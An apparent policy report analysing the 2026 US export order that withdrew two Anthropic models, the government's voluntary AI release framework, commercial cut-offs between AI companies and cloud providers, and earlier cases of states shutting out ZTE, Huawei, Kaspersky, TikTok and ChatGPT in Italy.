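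These tests are not conclusive, because they cover only the tasks in one report. The technique that Amazon demonstrated on easy flaws might also have worked on harder ones. Officials may also have had other evidence, and Semafor mentions warnings from companies besides Amazon. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But the department published no evaluation, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that the company's old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong.

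Some critics think security was a pretext for the order. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were continuing their feud with Anthropic. The order came three months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and Hegseth celebrated it that weekend by posting that events kept proving him right to have removed Anthropic. The government is also not known to have sent a letter to other developers whose models could do the same things.

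Later events fit this theory less well. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and get Fable back on sale "as soon as possible", and the department lifted the order soon after a technical fix. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had taken over Anthropic's classified military work. An official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the order in place through the autumn, when the company was preparing to sell shares.

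Amazon's motives are also disputed, though it was probably sincere. Analysts quoted by Roytburg point out that Amazon competes with Anthropic and would not suffer much if the leading developer stumbled. But Roytburg also reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, so Amazon put a very valuable investment at risk by raising the alarm. Some reports say Amazon told Anthropic before it told the White House.

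Officials probably had a real fear but weak evidence for it, though their quarrel with Anthropic may have made them less patient. The order gave them leverage whatever their motive, because Anthropic could not sell its best models until Lutnick was satisfied.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

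Anthropic's promises about its future conduct matter more. In the letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

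Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. When a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help them. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, give them a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continues testing arrangements that were nearly two years old, but the compute is a real concession because Anthropic was short of it.

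It is still unclear how far these promises bind the company. In his 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Working together on releases might mean giving the government notice of a launch or asking its permission. The government has not published the protocols, its evidence about the jailbreak, or its test for deciding whether Anthropic has broken its promises.

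Anthropic has limited grounds to object to this power, since it believes governments should be able to block unsafe models. It argues that the power should come from a statute and be exercised through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It can refuse a secret demand without contradicting itself, but it would find it hard to refuse all government testing.

### OpenAI and the voluntary framework

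OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. Instead, it first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

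OpenAI delayed its launch by 12 days, though no export order forced it to. It had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and such a delay is much less disruptive than a recall after launch. The episode also shows that a developer can face this kind of pressure without having fought with the Pentagon.

Both companies faced a policy that officials were still writing. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. Under the order, officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order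 without a statute authorizing it.

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gives the best public account of the contents, based on people familiar with the matter. The framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and so probably those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It might not cover those of SpaceX and Meta.

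The framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This exemption is odd if the danger is hacking, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A company that keeps its models closed can obey an order to switch them off, so the government has more control over it than over a company that releases its weights.

The government has resisted releasing the framework's text. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*) and obtained 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November, the White House's cyber office had declined to hand over key documents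 despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. Some on the right agree. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, called the executive order an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it, and repeated the charge after the GPT-5.6 request in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

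The White House rejects the description "licensing in practice". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that one official told CNBC the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The official is partly right about the law, since a developer could in theory ignore the framework and launch. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the executive order's path. Kessler signs off on export controls, so a developer would be reckless to treat the framework as optional. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description for the few companies the framework covers, although they lack the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a real licensing law would normally give them.

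### Is this worse than a procurement ban?

An export order is faster than a blacklisting and reaches much further, and a developer has fewer ways to fight it.

| | Blacklisting, from February 2026 | Export order, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Some agencies stopped the same day; the Pentagon gave itself six months | Anthropic shut the models down the same day |
| Direct reach | Government work, and the contractors willing to obey | Every customer for two models, worldwide, and Anthropic's foreign staff |
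| Help needed from other companies | A great deal | None |
| Main defence | Anthropic sued and overturned most of it | Anthropic negotiated and changed its safeguards |
| Outcome | A court suspended the boycott after 27 days; one designation remains | Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, on conditions |

Even a successful lawsuit might not have helped Anthropic in June. Anthropic obtained its March injunction 17 days after filing, which is quick for a case of this kind. If it had sued on Monday 15 June and a judge had moved equally fast, the ruling would have come on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned.

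It would also have had a weaker case. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies. A developer would have to show that the order went beyond the export control statute or violated the Constitution. In the Pentagon case, officials' angry public statements helped Anthropic prove retaliation. Lutnick gave no reasons in his June letter, so a court would have had much less evidence of retaliation.

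Still, the June order did limited damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have built much on it, and they could use Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also remained a frontier developer after losing its newest models for 18 days. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it released an upgraded Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and a Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

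A broader order would have cost Anthropic much more, and nothing in the government's legal theory limits it to new models. If Anthropic had withdrawn every version of Claude for those 18 days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion in sales at its average second-quarter rate (18 × $11.6 billion / 91). It would also have lost any later sales to customers who switched to other models and did not return.

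### What happened to foreign users?

The order applied to allies as well as adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else. Axios reported that the withdrawal "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies, whose security teams could no longer use the models to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

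Allies also had to wait longer. The partial release on 26 June went to American institutions, and foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. Semafor reported that European officials and others were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers described the American power as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI.

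The end of the formal order did not fully restore foreign access. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but by then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. Since Anthropic no longer needed a licence, this delay seems to have come from its understanding with officials, which foreign customers could not read or challenge. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

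There is little evidence so far that foreign customers have left Anthropic because of the order. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, thinks they may drift towards domestic alternatives, but says that China has its own models while Europe has "no real answer". A European bank that moved from Claude to ChatGPT would face the same risk, because OpenAI is subject to the same export law. To avoid that risk, the bank would have to run a downloadable model on its own hardware, which might be some months behind the best American models.

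## When do suppliers cut off AI companies by their own decision?

Private suppliers have cut off AI companies mainly because of competition. Anthropic has done this three times since June 2025, each time to a rival or a company that a rival seemed about to buy. Cloud providers have also dropped customers for breaking their acceptable-use rules. There is no public record of a cloud provider cutting off a frontier developer over its safety commitments, though a provider could disadvantage a developer in ways outsiders would struggle to see.

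### When AI developers cut off others

Anthropic and OpenAI are intermediaries too, because many companies build products on their models. Coding tools such as Windsurf and Cursor let programmers choose among models from several developers. The toolmakers buy access to the models through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

| Who lost access | Trigger | Notice | Grounds | Result |
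| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windsurf, from Anthropic, June 2025 | Reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf | Less than five days, by Windsurf's account | Competition with OpenAI, and scarce compute | Windsurf found other sources for older Claude models and regained full access in July under a new owner |
| OpenAI, from Anthropic, July 2025 | OpenAI staff used Claude's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5 | None reported | A ban on building competing products | OpenAI kept access for benchmarking and safety tests |
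| xAI staff, from Anthropic, January 2026 | xAI staff used Claude through Cursor | None reported | A policy towards major competitors | xAI expected to lose productivity and to build its own coding tools |
| Cursor, from OpenAI, August 2026 | SpaceX bought Cursor | 76 days | A right to cancel after a change of owner | OpenAI extended the deadline, then signed a new agreement in December |

Anthropic was open about its motive for cutting off Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of compute. Both reasons could be true, since a company short of chips has to turn someone away and has reason to choose a customer that is about to join a rival. Windsurf offered to pay for full capacity, but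 Anthropic refused, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

The American Bazaar reports that even before the cut-off, Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, when competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. After the cut-off, Windsurf stopped offering its free users direct access to the older Claude models, and programmers who wanted Claude Sonnet 4 had to connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf had lost a main supplier over OpenAI's planned purchase, but the purchase then fell through and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

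Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. It relied on its written terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, as The American Bazaar reports. OpenAI replied that its use was normal for the industry and served benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025). Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the two companies disagreed mostly about where testing ends and product development begins. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, nine days after losing access, so the cut-off can't have delayed the launch much.

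In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a memo from xAI co-founder Tony Wu, who said Cursor had told him that Anthropic was applying a new policy to "all its major competitors". Wu told staff that the loss would hurt productivity but push xAI to develop its own coding products, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. SpaceX absorbed xAI the next month and bought Cursor for $60 billion in August. A cut-off can encourage a competitor to build or buy its own tools, although SpaceX surely had other reasons for so large a purchase.

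OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor because SpaceX had bought the company. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI proposed to end supply on 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. It would not provide any new models before then, including its forthcoming Astra.

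*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the research firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal was a competitive move that strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI's later conduct suggests that its worry about misuse was at least partly sincere. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December signed a new agreement that brought Astra to Cursor, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Cursor's users never lost the models they already had, but they apparently had to wait for Astra.

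None of these cut-offs seems to have done lasting harm, mainly because the customers could get a comparable model from another developer almost immediately. They also show that a safety-focused developer treats its rivals much as any other supplier would. Kaplan's reasoning applies equally to Anthropic's own suppliers. If it is odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, it is just as odd for Google to sell chips to Anthropic. Google does so because it owns a valuable stake in Anthropic and earns a great deal from it. If Google stopped selling them, Anthropic could hardly object on principle.

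### Microsoft and OpenAI's board in 2023

A supplier can also influence who runs a developer without cutting anything off. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no formal power over the decision. It learned of the dismissal only just before the public did.

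In practice, Microsoft had a great deal of power. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud and received much of Microsoft's investment as cloud credit instead of cash. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

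This offer undermined the board's strongest threat, which was to let the company fail. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have made sense if the company's failure would have stopped or slowed its research, but Microsoft could have continued the same research with the same people, outside the board's authority. Nadella said that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

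Microsoft is not known to have threatened to withhold compute, though Forbes reported that some investors hoped it would. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety either. A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's staff also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at $86 billion. They might have forced the board to back down without Microsoft's help, but their threat to leave was much more credible because they could move to Microsoft, which had jobs for them, chips and a licence.

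OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023, when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. In a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute, and it now accounts for only about a third of OpenAI's signed compute contracts. OpenAI could therefore keep part of its service running if Microsoft stopped supplying it. However, Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 percent in the restructuring and kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive again, Microsoft could still hire the staff and let them build on technology it is licensed to use.

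Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might face a similar problem. If directors chosen by the Trust removed the company's leaders, its staff could move to a supplier that already has the chips. They would lose more time than OpenAI's staff would have lost, unless that supplier also had a licence to Claude's underlying technology.

### Musk's conditions for Anthropic

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that after SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May, Musk posted that SpaceX had the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". The companies' press release did not mention this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract contains it.

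Musk presented the condition as a general policy, writing in posts quoted by Willison that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before and was impressed. He also had a practical reason to lease the data centre, since his company had already moved its training to a newer one.

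The condition may add little to SpaceX's legal rights, because once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. The condition would matter if the contract let SpaceX use it before then, or take the chips back immediately. Musk would then decide whether a competitor had harmed humanity, a phrase vague enough to cover almost any serious misuse of Claude. If the contract doesn't contain the condition, SpaceX could not rely on it in court, but Anthropic would still have to consider Musk's opinion of the company when planning for 2027.

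SpaceX is more likely to leave because of an ordinary shortage, which is the reason Musk gave for keeping the agreement short. In posts quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide "a reasonable off-ramp". Gene Munster, an investor interviewed by Roytburg, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of still existing after two years. He thought the wording of any clause mattered less than Musk's tendency to change his mind. So far Musk has moved in Anthropic's favour, and SpaceX has rented the company much more capacity since May.

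### What acceptable-use clauses allow

Cloud contracts usually include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. The provider writes the policy and is the first to decide whether a customer has broken it. A customer that disagrees can sue, but the provider will probably have cut off its service by then.

This happened to Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives that ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day, saying that Parler could not control posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline that night and sued the next morning, but ten days later a judge refused to make AWS restore the service. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's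 *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains in detail how the clauses worked.

Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a serious breach. One clause did, but the next let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service, and a third let AWS suspend service as soon as it determined that Parler was in breach. The 30-day period therefore gave Parler almost no protection.

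AWS had little trouble finding a breach. Its policy banned content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable" and activities that might harm AWS's reputation. Parler had also promised that its users would comply, which made it responsible for their posts. It did not deny that some posts broke the rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

Parler's other arguments also failed. It alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter, Parler's competitor, but had no evidence that the two companies had ever discussed Parler. It could not claim a First Amendment violation because the amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Parler also warned that the suspension threatened it with "extinction", but weakened this argument by conceding that damages could compensate for much of the harm.

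Parler came back on 15 February with a smaller hosting company, five weeks after it went offline. Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores the same weekend that AWS suspended it, which made winning back users much harder. It never regained the popularity it had at the start of January.

Microsoft acted more slowly and withdrew much less when it enforced a similar rule in 2025. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls obtained by mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit this, and nine days after the article it hired a law firm for a formal review.

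In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith told staff on 25 September that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, because the company had promised not to read its customers' data in such investigations. They still found evidence that supported parts of the article. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

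The unit seems to have moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, before Microsoft withdrew its services, according to an extract from The Guardian in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Microsoft had seven weeks between the article and the withdrawal to check its facts, but the unit could use that time to find another provider.

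### Could a provider use these clauses against Anthropic?

Safety commitments don't breach acceptable-use policies, which forbid harmful uses. A provider could more easily invoke such a policy against a developer whose models had helped hackers than against one with unusually strict safeguards. But every developer with many users has some who misuse its models. If Anthropic's contract made it responsible for its users' conduct, as Parler's did, a provider that wanted to end the contract could probably find a breach.

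Anthropic would have better defences than Parler. It could show that it works hard to block misuse, and because it has promised AWS more than $100 billion, it has presumably negotiated better terms than Parler could. A judge might also be more willing to keep the service running during a lawsuit, since many businesses depend on it.

However, Anthropic would find it much harder to recover from a cut-off. Parler needed only ordinary servers, and the Israeli unit mostly needed storage. Anthropic needs data centres full of specialised chips, and few providers have enough to spare. Parler recovered in five weeks, but Anthropic could take many months unless its other suppliers could replace the lost capacity.

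### Quieter forms of exclusion

No cloud provider is publicly known to have abruptly cut off a frontier developer over its safety commitments. This is good evidence that none has, because customers would notice the loss of service within minutes, making a cutoff almost impossible to hide. Anthropic's largest providers also kept serving it in March 2026, while the Pentagon was telling them to stop. But a provider could weaken a developer without cutting it off, by giving it low priority in a shortage, charging it more or delivering its chips late.

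It is hard to prove that a supplier has given a customer low priority, because the shortage is usually real. When Anthropic turned Windsurf away, it was short of compute and also didn't want to supply a rival. Outsiders know which reason mattered more only because Kaplan told them. An executive at a big cloud company probably wouldn't be as frank about a competitor, because an antitrust regulator could use the statement as evidence.

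A high price is equally ambiguous. Anthropic pays more for short-term compute than for long-term compute, but most suppliers charge extra for flexibility. Showing that a supplier was penalising Anthropic would require knowing what other customers paid for the same chips, in similar amounts and at about the same time, and companies rarely publish those prices.

A supplier could do the most damage without attracting attention by delivering late. If a developer expects its compute to double every year and all its deliveries start to arrive three months late, it would have only 84 percent of the compute it had planned for (2^−0.25 = 0.84). Its compute would still be 68 percent higher than a year earlier (2^0.75 = 1.68), so it would appear to outsiders to be growing fast. The supplier could blame construction or electricity problems, which often delay data centres.

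The developer would know more than outsiders, but it would have reasons to keep quiet. A public accusation would antagonise a supplier the developer couldn't quickly replace, and might worry its investors and customers. A court or an antitrust regulator could compare how the supplier had treated all its customers, but only if someone gave it grounds to investigate. Even clear evidence of unequal treatment would not show that safety commitments were the cause, because a cloud company that builds its own models has the same commercial reason to hold back any rival.

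## What happened to other technology companies that states shut out?

Since 2017, foreign governments have cut ZTE, Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and OpenAI off from suppliers or customers. All five are still in business, but the damage varied widely. ZTE stopped operating within a month, while OpenAI lost its Italian customers for four weeks and suffered no visible harm. The companies that regained access had something to offer the government concerned, and those that remained shut out survived on sales elsewhere.

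### ZTE ran out of parts in 24 days

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, admitted 380 violations of US export rules in 2017 and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department held back a harsher punishment, an order denying ZTE any American exports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE told officials in March 2018 that it had made false statements to them about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. This led the department to activate the denial order on 15 April.

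A denial order cuts a company off from its suppliers by forbidding anyone to provide it with items subject to US export rules. ZTE lost Qualcomm's processors and Lumentum's optical chips, according to Fortune (2018). American companies provided only an estimated 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, as reported by JD Supra, a legal news site, but a phone can't ship without its processor, so the rest were of little use. On 9 May, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased". It still had enough cash, but nobody was allowed to sell it the parts it needed.

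ZTE survived because of political intervention. Four days after that announcement, President Trump posted that he and President Xi of China were working to get the company "back into business, fast". The law firm Steptoe took a later post as confirmation that the administration was using ZTE as leverage in trade talks. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior leadership, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*. The department lifted the order on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it.

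ZTE's revenue fell 21 percent in 2018, from about RMB 108.8 billion to RMB 85.5 billion. It lost RMB 6.98 billion that year, and the $1 billion penalty (roughly RMB 6.5 billion) can explain most of the loss. ZTE (2019) expected to be profitable again by the first quarter of 2019. However, the settlement put the company on probation for ten years, and officials can bring the denial order back if it breaks the terms before June 2028.

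### Huawei kept growing before it shrank

Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese competitor, suffered more slowly. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Huawei had stockpiled chips, a temporary licence let some trade continue, and factories in Taiwan could still make the chips it designed. Its revenue still rose 19.1 percent that year, to $121 billion. *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year* (Barrett, 2020) reports that Huawei's chairman thought the company would otherwise have sold $12 billion more. If he was right, the listing reduced Huawei's 2019 sales by 9 percent (12/133).

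In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or technology, which covered nearly all advanced chips. In August it widened that rule, added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and ended the temporary licence (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, 2020; Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. New Huawei phones had already lost Google's apps, and few people outside China wanted phones without them.

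Huawei reported that its revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, two years after the listing, from CNY 891.4 billion to CNY 636.8 billion. TechNode (2022) reports that sales to consumers halved, while sales to telecoms carriers fell only 7 percent. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get parts for it. Sales of businesses such as Honor also help explain why profit rose 76 percent that year.

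Huawei's revenue had climbed back to CNY 880.9 billion by 2025, close to its 2020 record, according to Nikkei Asia's *Huawei revenues nearly back to pre-US-clampdown level amid AI boom*. The recovery was mostly in China. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025* (2026) puts China's share of revenue at about 70 percent, up from roughly half in 2018. Sales outside China were therefore about CNY 264 billion in 2025 (0.3 × 880.9), down from around CNY 350 billion before the listing. Huawei also had to spend 21.8 percent of its 2025 revenue on research, partly to replace technology it could no longer buy.

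Huawei never reached a settlement like ZTE's. On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in New York found it and three subsidiaries guilty of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations, Fraud* (2026). The verdict supports some of the government's original accusations, but it came seven and a half years after officials put Huawei on the Entity List, a step that did not require a jury verdict.

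### Kaspersky lost the American market in two stages

Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, at first lost only the US government's business. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove its software because officials feared Russian intelligence could exploit it. In December Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government. Kaspersky told a court that its federal licences were worth less than $54,000, so the direct loss was trivial.

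Private companies did most of the damage to Kaspersky. The retailer Best Buy stopped selling its software and Twitter refused its advertising (Gray, 2018, *Twitter Bans Ads from Russian Computer Security Company Kaspersky Lab*), though no law required either step. According to CyberScoop, Kaspersky's North American sales fell 25 percent in 2018, but its worldwide revenue rose 4 percent to $726 million, helped by 27 percent growth in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa.

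This is a troubling precedent for Anthropic, which also earned almost nothing from the government that blacklisted it. But the comparison has limits. An antivirus program can read every file on a computer, so a customer who suspects its maker has good reason to switch, and many other companies sold equally good antivirus software. Anthropic's customers mostly did not believe that it was a saboteur, and they wanted Claude in particular.

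In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from the entire American market, using a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit technology transactions linked to foreign adversaries. SiliconANGLE's *US bans Russian antivirus software maker Kaspersky over national security concerns* (2024) reports that the ban stopped new sales on 20 July and security updates on 29 September. Antivirus software is nearly worthless without updates, so Kaspersky lost its existing customers too. Fortune (2024) reported that the company began closing its US operations on 20 July, a month after the announcement.

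Kaspersky had opened its source code to inspection and moved much of its data processing to Switzerland, but neither step ended the Russian government's power over it. It survived by selling in other markets. It reported sales of $822 million for 2024, the year of the ban (Lanka Business News, *Kaspersky reports 2024 financial results with record revenue*), and about $836 million for 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026). The departure of Western competitors from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine probably helped.

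### TikTok and the $850 billion threat

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, any app store that distributed TikTok or company that hosted it would face a penalty of up to $5,000 per American user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was around $850 billion.

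No supplier was willing to take that risk. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, TikTok went offline late the next day, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Anthropic's suppliers never faced a comparable penalty in 2026, because no statute backed Hegseth's boycott. TikTok's case suggests that the same companies would immediately drop a developer if Congress ordered them to and set a large enough fine.

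TikTok came back within a day because Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law, and its hosting companies relied on his word. Apple and Google waited for written assurances from the attorney general and restored the app to their stores on 13 February. Trump then postponed enforcement several times while the US and Chinese governments negotiated.

The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 percent of a new American company (Schulze, 2026, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. By then TikTok had more than 200 million American users (Huamani, 2026), so the uncertainty had not driven people away. The US and Chinese governments finalised the deal between them, and a seven-member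 board with an American majority now oversees data protection and content moderation, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's case is the only one of the five in which a government acted against a frontier AI developer. On 30 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself the next day, so the authority didn't need an intermediary. Anthropic similarly withdrew its own models in June 2026.

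In April the authority published a list of conditions. OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI gave no figure for lost revenue, but Italy was one of many markets and the product was growing very fast.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT in early 2023 affected users by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around internet blocks. ChatGPT had hardly any comparable competitors at the time, so users had good reason to evade the block or wait. A developer whose model became unavailable for a month today would lose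 many users to another model.

### What decided the outcomes

| Company | Legal tool | Intermediaries | Time until it bit | Measured loss | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZTE | US denial order, 2018 | Component makers | 24 days | Revenue down 21% in 2018 | Readmitted after 89 days, on probation |
| Huawei | US Entity List, 2019, and wider chip controls, 2020 | Chip makers worldwide, Google | About two years | Revenue down 29% in 2021 | Still listed; revenue near its record by 2025 |
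| Kaspersky | US federal ban, 2017 | Retailers and an advertising platform, by choice | Within about a year | North American sales down 25% in 2018 | Kept selling to the American public until 2024 |
| Kaspersky | US sales ban, 2024 | Resellers | One month | The whole US market | Left the US; worldwide revenue still grew |
| TikTok | US law, 2024 | App stores and hosting companies | Immediate at the deadline | Under a day offline, 25 days out of app stores | ByteDance sold about 80% of the US business |
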